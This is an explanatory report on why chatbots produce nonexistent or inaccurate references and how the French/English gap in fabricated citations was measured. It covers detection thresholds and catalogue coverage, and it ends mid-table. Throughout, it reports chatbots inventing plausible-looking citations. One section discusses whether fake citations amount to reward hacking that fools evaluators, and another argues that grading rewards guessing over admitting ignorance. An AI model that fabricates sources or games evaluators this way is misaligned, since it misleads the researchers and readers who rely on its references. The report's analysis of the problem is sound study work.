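# Accuracy of chatbot citations by language and subject: English, French and thinly covered topics compared

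## What is a nonexistent reference, and how does a chatbot produce one?

A nonexistent reference is a reference to a work that nobody ever published. It looks like an ordinary bibliography entry, with authors, a title, a journal, a year and page numbers. Researchers also call these references fabricated, fictitious or hallucinated. Scholars occasionally cited nonexistent sources long before computers could write, usually through carelessness. The subject drew much wider attention after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in fluent prose and lists references when asked.

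The share of those references that are real depends on the chatbot, the subject and, it seems, the language. Las Vergnas (2023) asked ChatGPT for works in French and in English, and found that 90% of the French references did not exist, compared with 27% of the English ones. Chatbots have improved since then, but *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 55.4% of 24,518 responses still named an article whose title a bibliographic search could not find. The figure was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026.

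### How a model writes a reference

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text, its training data, to predict how a piece of writing continues. The model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that might come next, the software picks one of the likelier ones, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that training always requires the model to guess the next word.

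References suit this procedure because they follow a rigid template, in which initials follow a surname, a title follows the year, and a journal follows the title. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot fills the template with names, venues and technical terms that often occur together in one field, such as the author Vaswani and the conference NeurIPS in machine learning. Each is a likely continuation of the text before it, but nothing in the procedure checks that they all belong to one publication.

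An early error also affects the rest of the reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 nonexistent references in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, describes a drift in which the model picks a linguistically likely token with no basis in fact, and later tokens stay consistent with it. If the first surname is wrong, for example, the title tends to be one that the wrongly named person might have written. The result is more coherent than a random mixture of parts, and so harder to spot.

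An experiment suggests that a model can get some parts of a reference right and others wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine fairly small open models write 108,000 references on fifty computer-science topics. They checked each part against the OpenAlex catalogue, with a web search in doubtful cases. When asked for fifteen works at a time, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the year right in 40.6% of references, the title in 40.2%, the journal or conference in 38.6% and the authors in 13.1%. It got the whole reference right in 8.0%.

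Chen and colleagues then trained a simple detector for each part of the reference to recognise errors in that part from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part they were trained on, and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. A detector that could recognise a wrong author was therefore almost useless for recognising a wrong title. This model, at least, seems to have no single internal signal that separates real references from invented ones.

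A model can also write "I don't know", but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". To illustrate the result, they asked three chatbots in May 2025, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or year right.

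*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related possibility that training could directly reward invented references, even when the model could have produced real ones. Checking references takes a lot of work, so most training and evaluation procedures skip it. An answer with an invented reference then looks as well supported to the evaluator as an answer with a real one.

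Anthropic's experiments on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku show one way a chatbot can end up inventing an answer instead of declining to give one. The model declines by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names switch that default off. Sometimes this happens when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, and it then invents something plausible. The same can happen with references. Anthropic's longer paper on these experiments, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes a case in which the model had to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and gave one that he did not write.

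Whether the user asks for references also matters. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions on the same topics with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers given without that request contained no formal references, real or invented.

### An invented article, part by part

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model returned an article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV stands for customer lifetime value). The reference listed four authors, Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, and gave the source as the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*,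 volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10, 2010.

Several parts of the invented reference are real. In 2005 Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee published "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. The invented title starts with the same four words, then differs. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real researchers who published an article with Vijay Mahajan in 2007 on the emotions that products evoke. GPT-4.1 kept their surnames in the right order but gave them the wrong initials. The journal named in the invented reference also exists. It had reached volume 14 by 2013, so volume 12 is about right for 2010.

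Niimi treats the rest of the title and the numbers as fictitious, and names no source for the other two authors. The tracing is based on resemblance, not on a record of what happened inside the model, but a matching run of title words and two surnames in the same order would be a strange coincidence. Someone who knows the marketing literature might well recognise the opening of the title, two of the authors and the journal, and so trust the reference more.

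İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, uses the term "chimeric reference" for a reference that combines plausible elements, some of them from real publications, to describe a publication that does not exist. İlter found nine of these in a sample of survey papers about language models. One gives the correct identifier for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but alters the title and invents the list of authors. A reader who follows the identifier will find a real paper and may take that as confirmation that the reference is correct.

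### Nonexistent, inaccurate and unsupportive references

An inaccurate reference points to a real work but gets some of its details wrong, such as the year, the journal or the identifier. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) counted a work as real if they could find one that matched, or nearly matched, in both title and authors. They therefore treated a real article cited with the wrong journal as an error in the reference, not a nonexistent work. A real journal's name is weak evidence that an article exists, because only 2% of the nonexistent articles in their sample named an invented journal.

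The distinction matters because a chatbot can cite mostly real papers and still get many of their details wrong. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that chatbots from mid-2025 had found and a human searcher had not. Only 22 were nonexistent, but another 408 had at least one wrong detail, and the remaining 211 were entirely correct. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, about 77% of the responses from each of two Claude models named a real article, but Claude Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%.

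Studies do not use terms consistently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a set of test cases for reference-checking software, treats a wrong year or venue as a type of hallucination, and always labels a reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. Walters and Wilder would count many of those as real works with mistakes. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include many real works cited with errors, as well as nonexistent ones.

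A reference can also be complete and correct and still fail to support the sentence it follows. If a chatbot cited the real article by Fader, Hardie and Lee as evidence that red packaging sells better, a catalogue check would not reveal the error. Only someone who read the article would notice. According to *MuninAI* (2026), a framework called CiteTracer separates the question of whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. The comparisons of French and English mostly concern whether the source exists.

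### The nonexistence rate

The nonexistence rate is the number of nonexistent references divided by the number of references checked. Las Vergnas calls this the *taux de fictivité* in French. The table below shows five of the references GPT-4.1 wrote in Niimi's main experiment.

| Reference from GPT-4.1 | Comparison with the real record | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and others, 2021, "Swin Transformer" | Matches | Correct |
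| Dosovitskiy and others, 2021, "An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" | Matches | Correct |
| Lewis and others, 2023, "Retrieval-augmented Generation" | Real paper from 2020; wrong year, venue and last author | Inaccurate |
| Zhou and others, 2023, "Self-Supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive" | Real title, but by Liu and others, 2021, in another journal | Inaccurate |
| Kossen and others, 2023, "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data" | No such paper | Nonexistent |

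One of the five references is nonexistent, so the rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Two more are inaccurate, and they count toward the total but not as nonexistent. These five only illustrate the calculation. In Niimi's full set of 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 were nonexistent, a rate of 17%.

Whether the reference in the fourth row counts as real depends on the rule used. Niimi went mainly by the title, which belongs to a real paper. Walters and Wilder also required the authors to match, or nearly match, and none do here. Under their rule the reference would be nonexistent, and the rate for the same five references would double to 40%.

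Refusals also complicate the measurement, because some chatbots now decline to give references they cannot vouch for. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses. Nonexistent articles made up 10.2% of all its responses but 21.3% of those in which it gave an answer. The second figure is the nonexistence rate as defined here, since a refusal contains no reference to check. The first is also informative, but a model can lower it by refusing more often. It would be misleading to use one figure for one chatbot and the other for its rival.

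### Answering from memory and answering with a search

A chatbot answers from memory when it produces references without looking anything up. "Memory" is a loose term, since the underlying model does not store a catalogue of references. It reproduces some references almost word for word and assembles others from parts, and it tends to be more accurate for works that its training data mention often. Niimi tested models this way to find out what they had retained, as did Chen and colleagues.

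A search-connected chatbot can retrieve web pages or database records before it answers, then copy the details of a reference from them instead of predicting those details. In the physics study, ChatGPT Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that searches the web at length before writing, produced no nonexistent references, and 78% of its references were correct in every detail. Errors are still possible with search, because it may miss the right work and the model still writes the final text token by token. But search changes the task so much that an error rate measured when a chatbot answers from memory is a poor guide to one that searches, and vice versa. Many current products can do either, depending on the settings and the request.

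### Three meanings of "language"

A claim that a chatbot is worse "in French" can refer to the language of the user's request, the chatbot's answer or the cited work. The chatbot usually answers in the language of the request, but not always. A historian in Lyon may write in French, receive an answer in French and want only books in English, while a student in Toronto may ask in English for articles in French.

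Studies often vary only one of these. Las Vergnas wrote both requests in French and changed only the language of the works requested, so the gap between 90% and 27% is between French and English literature. It does not show that a request in French produces more nonexistent references than the same request in English. Testing that would require writing the same request in both languages.

The two effects would also have different causes. If the language of the cited work matters, this is probably because the model's training data contained few bibliographic details of French publications. If the language of the request matters, the model may have learned the details but fail to produce them when asked in French.

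If chatbots invent references because the request is in French, people who work in French can write in English and still get the French works they need. Switching languages will not help if the cause is the literature itself, and a scholar of French law or of Quebec's schools cannot simply cite English works instead. People in small fields face a similar difficulty in any language, because each of their works may appear only a few times in a model's training data. They also have fewer colleagues who would recognise an invented title. Checking by hand is slow, and Xu and colleagues needed sixteen people and about a month to go through 2,530 suspect references.

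## What did the 2023 comparison of French and English references find?

The 90% and 27% figures come from *Do androids dream of fictional references?* (2023), an article by Olivier Las Vergnas, an emeritus professor of education in France. *Alliage*, a French journal on culture, science and technology, published it as *Les androïdes rêvent-ils de références fictives ?* (2024). Las Vergnas tested ChatGPT-3.5, which at that time answered without looking anything up. He states in the abstract that ChatGPT generated much of the article's text in collaboration with him, but this does not affect the counts because he looked up the references himself.

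### How the test worked

In May 2023, Las Vergnas chose six themes and asked ChatGPT for works on each, once for works in French and once for works in English. He wrote both requests in French and asked for publications from 2010 to 2020. He then searched for the references in Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature, and calculated the share that were fictitious.

He counted as fictitious both works he could not find and real works published well outside the ten years he had asked for, such as William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. The true rates of nonexistent references may therefore be somewhat lower than 90% and 27%.

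The date range in the request could also have affected the answers. Naser points out that hardly any studies have isolated the effect of asking for "recent" rather than "seminal" works. A request limited to 2010–2020 excludes older classics, which are often the works a model cites most accurately. The limit applied to both languages but may not have affected them equally.

### The results

French works did worse than English ones in all six themes.

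| Share of references counted as fictitious, May 2023 | Works in French | Works in English |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest theme | 60% | 0% |
| Highest theme | 100% | 70% |
| All six themes | 90% | 27% |

The French results were fairly uniform. If 60% of the references on one theme were fictitious and the average across the six themes was 90%, the other five must have averaged 96%, and none of them can have been below 80%. Someone asking for French works on any of these themes would have received a mostly fictitious list.

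The English results varied much more. On at least one theme every reference passed the check, and on another 70% failed. The failure rate averaged about 22% across the remaining four themes. Lists of English works were therefore not always reliable, and the worst English theme had a higher failure rate than the best French one.

The 27% is not a general rate for ChatGPT-3.5 and English literature, because other tests of the same chatbot produced very different figures. Scimex's *ChatGPT is getting better at citing research*, a science-news summary of a 2023 test, reports that 98% of GPT-3.5's references were fake when researchers asked it about learning health systems. In the same test, 20.6% of the references from GPT-4, the newer model at the time, were fake. *Medical writing*, from the McGill University Health Centre (MUHC) in Montreal, describes another 2023 test, in which ChatGPT fabricated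 69% of its references on medical questions. The comparison between French and English is more informative than the figure for either language alone, because Las Vergnas used the same themes and the same check for both.

### Las Vergnas's explanation

Las Vergnas thinks that ChatGPT reproduces references to works that appear often in its training data and pieces together references to rarer ones. If French works are rarer in those data, the chatbot will have to piece together French references more often. This could also explain why English themes differed so much, since some English-language subjects are thinly covered too.

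In the Montreal test, about 95% of the false references named recognized organizations or authors who had published on a related subject, which fits the second half of this explanation. The chatbot evidently had some relevant material to draw on, even where it had no complete reference to reproduce.

But Las Vergnas could not measure how often the training data mentioned the works, because OpenAI has not published those data. His results would look much the same if French references failed for some other reason, such as a weaker link in the model between French titles and their authors. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) later took up the question by testing whether models reproduce highly cited papers more accurately.

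### The language of the request did not vary

Because Las Vergnas wrote in French throughout, he tested only two of the four possible combinations of languages.

| | Works in French | Works in English |
|---|---|---|
| Request in French | 90% fictitious | 27% fictitious |
| Request in English | No test | No test |

When Las Vergnas asked in French for English works (first row), 73% of the references passed his check. ChatGPT could therefore produce real references when asked in French, so the language of the request cannot by itself explain a rate of 90%.

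Asking in French could still have worsened the results. An English request for the same English works might have brought the rate below 27%, and an English request for French works might have given more or less than 90%. The effect could also depend on the literature, since a French request might help the model recall French titles but make English ones slightly harder to recall. Only results for the second row could show this.

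Researchers have probably also published more in English than in French on most themes, which gives a chatbot more real works to choose from. A list of ten real English works may need only the best known among thousands, while the equivalent French list may have to include obscure works because there are fewer famous ones. The comparison does not separate the effect of the French language from the effect of a smaller literature, but a user who needs French sources faces both.

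### Could the check have created the gap?

Google Scholar is incomplete, so a real work missing from it can look fictitious. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large study of references in scientific papers, found that a fairly steady share of references matched nothing in the databases even before late 2022. The researchers attribute that share to errors in their own check. If Google Scholar covers French books and journals less well than English ones, the French figure is too high.

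Las Vergnas probably checked sixty references in each language. If so, he counted 54 French references and 16 English ones as fictitious. To bring the French rate down to the English one, 38 of the 54 French references, or 70%, would have to be real works from the right period. Gaps in a catalogue could well explain part of the difference, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

Asking ChatGPT whether a reference is real is no substitute for checking a catalogue. In an exchange that Las Vergnas prints, ChatGPT described a list of sociology references it had produced as entirely fictitious. But the list included *La démocratie Internet*, a real French book by the sociologist Dominique Cardon, which Seuil published in 2010 and Jochems (2011) reviewed for a Quebec social-work journal.

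### How many references did he check?

The article gives totals of 540/600 for French and 160/600 for English. These totals are the sums of the six percentages in each column, so the 600 is six times 100%, not the number of references in each language.

The article does not state the real number of references, but the arithmetic and one example suggest it was probably about ten per theme, or sixty per language. In that example, a printed exchange, Las Vergnas asked for references without saying how many he wanted, and ChatGPT gave ten. If each theme had the same number, all would contribute equally to the total, and adding the percentages would give the right overall rate.

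Small samples give uncertain results. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time, if its assumptions hold. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which suits small samples and rates near 0% or 100%.

| Assumed references per language | French works | English works |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 87–92% | 23–30% |
| 60 | 80–95% | 17–39% |

With sixty references, the figures are much less precise, but their intervals are still far apart. The two rates differ by 63 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 47 to 74.

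It would be unwise to rank the six themes by their individual figures. If a theme had ten references and none were fictitious, the true rate of fictitious references could still be as high as 28%. Seven fictitious references out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 40% to 89%, and six out of ten with 31% to 83%. The worst English theme scored higher than the best French one, but this could easily be due to chance.

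### References in one list are not independent

All of these intervals assume that each reference is an independent test, like a coin toss. But references in the same list share a theme, and the model writes them one after another, so an invented author or journal can influence the next entry. Ten references from one list therefore provide less information than ten from ten separate conversations.

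Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the references in a list are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For six lists of ten, the effective number of independent references is

60 ÷ (1 + 9ρ).

The effective sample size is sixty at ρ = 0 and six at ρ = 1. Nobody knows the value of ρ for these lists, but the spread of the English results suggests it was not zero. If every English reference had the same 27% chance of being fictitious, independently of the others, a set of six lists would include at least one with 70% or more fictitious references only about 3% of the time.

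The gap between French and English remains even after a fairly severe correction. At ρ = 0.56, the sixty references in each language would provide only as much information as ten independent ones. The intervals would then be about 60–98% for French and 9–57% for English, which are close but do not overlap.

Another way to compare the languages is to count each theme once, ignoring the individual references. If language made no difference and ties were impossible, the chance of French doing worse in all six themes would be ½⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance of one language or the other doing worse in all six would be 1 in 32, about 3%. This is weaker evidence than the gap between 90% and 27% might suggest, but it doesn't depend on how many references were in each list or how closely they were related.

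Neither calculation can show whether the result would hold for other themes, because Las Vergnas picked these six rather than sampling academic subjects at random. A different six might give a smaller gap, particularly if they included subjects with a large and widely cited French literature.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* accounts more directly for the similarity between answers to the same passage. The researchers gave the models 69 passages, each with a reference missing, and calculated intervals by drawing passages at random 10,000 times, keeping all the answers to each passage together. For the five models from 2026, the rate was 35.3%, with an interval of 29.2% to 41.8%. The study did not compare languages.

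### The July follow-up

Las Vergnas retested ChatGPT-3.5 in July 2023. In its lists of "real" references, 0% of the English references were now fictitious, while the French lists still averaged 50%. He concluded that English references had improved for topics on which the model was "particularly trained", but that the French results remained unsatisfactory.

The English result is weaker than it looks because one of the lists repeated another in a different order and added no new references. If all ten references in a list pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Ten different references that also passed would lower that limit to 16%, but repeating the same ten would not change it.

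The rule for what counted as real was also applied inconsistently. One of the two titles Las Vergnas prints from the repeated list is *How People Learn* (2000), edited by John Bransford, Ann Brown and Rodney Cocking. The book exists, but it came out ten years before the period he had asked for. Under the rule that made *Neuromancer* fictitious in May, it should have counted as fictitious too, and the rate of fictitious references for a list of ten would be at least 10%.

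The other title is *Preparing Teachers for a Changing World* (2005), edited by Linda Darling-Hammond and Bransford. ChatGPT dated it 2010, which made it appear to fall just inside the requested period. The book exists, so the reference is inaccurate, but whether 2005 is far enough outside the period for it to count as fictitious is a matter of judgement. If both books count as fictitious, the rate for that list rises to 20%.

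July's 0% is also not directly comparable with May's 27%, which covered all six themes. Las Vergnas reported the improvement only for themes he thought the model knew well, and at least one English theme had already scored 0% in May. If asking for "real" references was a change in the wording of the request, it could also have affected the answers, separately from any change OpenAI made to the model.

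French references may have improved more than his conclusion suggests. The French rate fell 40 percentage points, from 90% to 50%, while the English rate fell from 27% to zero and could not have fallen further. If the lists were comparable, the gap narrowed from 63 points to 50. A user who asked for French works would still have had to discard half of them.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

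Searches in French and English found no repeat of this comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. One may exist, but the 2023 figures appear to be the only direct measurement of the gap between French and English references. They apply to a chatbot that several generations of models have since replaced.

Las Vergnas has continued to write about AI. A short list of his work in the French vocational training magazine Inffo Formation (2026) includes three articles from 2025. One, written with ChatGPT-5, is about the illusion that an AI reflects on what it is told. Another is about how generative AI changes learning, and the third reviews thirteen years of research on digital technology, AI and adult education. Judging by their titles, none appears to be a new test of references.

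Newer tests of references have mostly varied factors other than language. Naser compared ten models, four academic fields and two ways of describing the age of the works, and asked each question three times, but did not compare languages. Adding a second language to the same design could have shown whether the gap between languages persists and whether it is larger for some models or fields.

The closest recent comparison of French and English is about medical diagnosis. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) tested five models in both languages and scored their final diagnoses from 0 to 3. The table shows how often each model scored 3.

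| Model | Request in English | Request in French |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama-405B | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| BioMistral | 26.4% | 20.6% |

Only Llama-405B showed a statistically clear difference between the languages in its average score for the final diagnosis. o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored almost the same in both. The differences were sometimes larger on another criterion, internal validity. Llama-405B received full marks in 55.0% of English answers and 42.5% of French ones, and DeepSeek-R1 in 59.2% and 51.1%.

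This study varied the language of the request, which Las Vergnas kept constant. Its results suggest that writing in French lowers some models' accuracy by a few percentage points and others' hardly at all, at least in diagnosis. But a diagnosis is the same in either language, so a model can reach it using medical knowledge from English texts. A reference to an article in a French journal consists of particular names, words and numbers that the model must have learned. The gap between languages could therefore be much larger for references to French works than for diagnosis.

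## How is a reference shown not to exist, and is the test fair to every language?

Researchers search for a cited work in the places where a real one should appear, and if they repeatedly fail to find it, they infer that it does not exist. But catalogues also lack some real works, and they generally cover English better than other languages, so the test is more likely to misjudge a real work as nonexistent if it is not in English. In the larger catalogues, the gap in coverage seems small for recent French journal articles. It is probably bigger for French books, and it is clearly large for research in Chinese.

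### The steps of a check

Anyone can check a single reference by searching for its title. Researchers checking thousands use a program, which first splits each reference into authors, title, journal, year and any DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register for an article or book. Reference styles vary so much that this step often goes wrong, particularly when text extracted from a PDF has lost its spaces. When Xu and colleagues could not match a reference anywhere, they had a language model split it again and then repeated the search.

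The program then searches one or more catalogues. Crossref is a register of DOIs and the details that publishers supply for each. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of roughly 250 million works, combines Crossref's records with those of a discontinued Microsoft catalogue and many smaller sources. Semantic Scholar adds works in computer science and biomedicine that Crossref may lack. Google Scholar has the broadest coverage, including entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists.

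Next, the program scores how closely each record it finds resembles the reference. Naser used a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

Title similarity here is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. References with a score of 80 or more were classed as "confirmed", those with 65 to 79 as "probable", and those with anything lower as "hallucinated". Naser counts only confirmed references as real in the main results.

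Suppose a chatbot cites *La démocratie Internet*, a real book by Dominique Cardon that ChatGPT called fictitious in 2023. The author and year are right, but the catalogue has the full title, *La démocratie Internet : promesses et limites*. The titles share three words out of six, so the citation scores 30 for the title, 20 for the author and 20 for the year, a total of 70. The program would class the book as nonexistent if the matching threshold were 80, but as real if it were 65. If the catalogue had also dropped the accent from *démocratie*, and the program treated the two spellings as different words, the titles would share only two words out of seven. The score would then fall to 57, below both thresholds.

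Xu and colleagues compared titles letter by letter, ignoring authors and years, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. They accepted a title only if it scored above 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. They tested this threshold on references from real papers and references written by chatbots. Of the references from real papers, 0.4% scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those written by chatbots. Because the rule checks only titles, a reference with a real title and invented authors will pass.

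The last step is to check some of the results by hand. Xu and colleagues spent a month doing this for all 2,530 references that their program had flagged among 2.2 million in published papers, and found that only 739 (29%) were invalid.

### How much the threshold matters

Naser calculated the results for ten small and mid-range models at both thresholds. The table gives the share of each model's references that counted as hallucinated.

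| Model | Threshold 80 | Threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser threshold cuts DeepSeek's rate by half and Llama 4 Maverick's by almost two-thirds, but hardly affects GPT-5-mini's. It also changes the ranking, since GPT-5-nano does better than Llama 4 Maverick at a threshold of 80 but worse at 65.

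To test which threshold was more accurate, Naser took 75 references from each of the three groups and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for them. It classified all 75 confirmed references as real, along with 71 of the probable ones and 8 of the supposedly hallucinated ones. Most references that scored between 65 and 79 therefore seem to be real works, often with mistakes in the details. This report classes them as inaccurate, not nonexistent, so a threshold of 80 misclassifies them.

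Across all ten models, 42% of references fell below 80 and 17% fell below 65. Applying the proportions from the web search to all 69,557 references gives a nonexistence rate of about 17%. That estimate is rough, because the samples were small and a language model did the checking. For example, one sample of 75 contained 8 real works, so the true share of real works could be from about 5% to 20%.

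A strict threshold could create or widen a gap between languages in the same way if references to French works more often score just below it. Naser did not compare languages, but says poorer catalogue records might change the results in some areas, including non-English scholarship.

### Why real works fail the check

Translated titles are probably the worst problem for a word-matching program. In Naser's formula, a reference with the right authors and year starts with 40 points. It then needs a title similarity of at least 0.67 to reach the 80-point threshold, or 0.42 to reach the 65-point threshold. A French title and its English translation share few words, so the reference would normally miss both.

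This can happen even when the chatbot gives the original title correctly. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* that most papers in other languages also have an English title and abstract, and that OpenAlex may record these instead of the originals. A real French article might then appear in the catalogue only under its English title.

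Accents and punctuation cause smaller losses. In *OpenAlex : révolution ou défi pour la bibliométrie ?*, Bordignon (2024) looked up the publications of the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. An automatic query returned nothing for a few works that a manual search found, apparently because of accents and punctuation in their titles.

Other works have no record to match. Many older books and small-press books have no DOI, so Crossref does not list them. This affects the humanities more than medicine, where researchers mostly publish articles. A report published only on a website may leave no trace if the site closes and no web archive has copied it. If archives keep fewer copies of French sites than of English ones, references to French reports will also fail the test more often.

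Small regional journals are also easy to miss. Chavarro, Alperin and Willinsky (2025), in *On the Open Road to Universal Indexing*, examined 47,625 active journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. OpenAlex had at least one article from 71% of them, but from 97% of those with Crossref DOIs, so roughly nine in ten or more of the missing journals had no Crossref DOIs. The researchers describe the barriers to inclusion as partly financial and partly linguistic.

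### How well do catalogues cover French and other languages?

The fairness of the check depends on the share of real French works that a catalogue contains. Several studies partly measure this share. Van Bellen, in *O Author, Where Art Thou?*, used data from January 2023 to look up articles from Érudit, a Quebec platform whose journals publish largely in French. Sachwald (2023) counted the journals behind the social science and humanities articles in HAL, France's national research archive. Maddi and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical and disciplinary coverage of open access journals*, started from an international register of 62,701 free-to-read journals and similar publications. The table lists their figures with Bordignon's. Scopus and Web of Science are subscription catalogues that choose which journals to include.

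| Real works | Catalogue | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Érudit articles with a DOI | OpenAlex | 95% |
| École des Ponts publications, 2018–2022 | OpenAlex | 93% |
| Free-to-read journals worldwide | OpenAlex | 55% |
| Journals behind HAL articles, 2020 | Scopus | 42% |
| Journals behind HAL articles, 2020 | Web of Science | 39% |
| Active Érudit journals | Web of Science | 27% |

The Érudit figure is the most useful for French. Almost all Érudit articles have a DOI, so a check using OpenAlex should find about 19 in 20 of them, provided the titles match. The École des Ponts figure is weaker evidence about language, since engineers in France publish a lot in English. None of these figures covers French books. A study that relied on Web of Science alone would reject so many real French articles that its results would mean little.

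Céspedes and colleagues instead measured each language's share of each catalogue. The share of articles in French is about four times as large in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, where more than 96% of articles are in English. OpenAlex labels 75% of its articles as English, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated the true figure at 68%. Only about three-quarters of the articles OpenAlex labels as French are in French, so a count based on the labels would exaggerate its French coverage.

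Google Scholar, which Las Vergnas used for his 2023 comparison, probably covers French best. In *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2018) gathered 2.4 million citations to well-known English-language works from the three catalogues. Depending on the subject area, Google Scholar had 93–96% of these citations, Scopus 35–77% and Web of Science 27–73%. Of the citations found only in Google Scholar, 19–38% came from works in languages other than English. The much smaller *Do Google Scholar, Scopus and the Web of Science speak your language?* looked at six academics who published mainly in French, German or Portuguese. Nearly all their most-cited works in Google Scholar were in their own language, and Scopus and Web of Science had few of them. Both studies are several years old, and neither started from a complete list of French works.

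OpenAlex handles Chinese papers much worse than French ones. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found that 60–70% of OpenAlex's records for China from 2003 to 2011 came from CNKI, the country's main national database. By 2016 the share was close to zero, possibly because CNKI had restricted access from abroad. A check might therefore find a real Chinese article from 2008 but miss a similar one from 2018. In a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese. Some records also listed only the first author, which lowers the score of a reference that names them all.

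### Equal rates that look unequal

A catalogue that covers French works less completely than English ones can make a chatbot appear to invent French references more often, even when it invents them equally often in both languages. For example, a chatbot might give 100 English and 100 French references, of which 30 in each language do not exist. If the catalogue contains every real English work but lacks 20% of the 70 real French ones, the measured rate of nonexistent references is 30% in English but 44% in French, because 14 real French works are wrongly rejected.

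If *f* is the true nonexistence rate and *m* is the share of real works that the check misses, the reported rate is

*f* + *m*(1 − *f*).

Solving for *f* gives a correction:

*f* = (reported rate − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

For the French references, the true rate of invention is (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.30. The size of the distortion depends on how often the chatbot invents references.

| True rate | Reported rate if the check misses 20% of real works |
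|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 90% | 92% |

Catalogue gaps are a greater problem for tests of recent, more accurate chatbots than for the French test of 2023. When a chatbot invents almost no references, real works missing from the catalogues can account for the whole result, but such gaps hardly matter when almost every reference is invented.

A catalogue's general coverage may not give the right value of *m* for the correction. Chatbots tend to name well-known works, which catalogues are more likely to contain, so using general coverage figures would probably overcorrect. A better way to estimate *m* is to take real references of the same kind from French articles published before ChatGPT's release, run them through the same check and count how many fail.

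The check can also wrongly accept an invented reference because its title resembles a real one. This may happen more often in English because there are more English titles to resemble, and it would make English citations look more accurate than they are. Running the check on deliberately invented titles in each language would show how often it happens.

### Subtracting the errors from before chatbots

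In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues used older references as a control. They searched a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published since 2020, and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched, and to clean up badly split titles, which left 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

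Some references still matched nothing, but Zhao and colleagues did not call all of these nonexistent. Before late 2022, few authors could have been using chatbots, yet a steady share of references already went unmatched. The researchers subtracted that share and attributed only the excess to chatbots. The table shows the excess in August 2025.

| Collection | Main subjects | Excess unmatched references | Estimated number that month |
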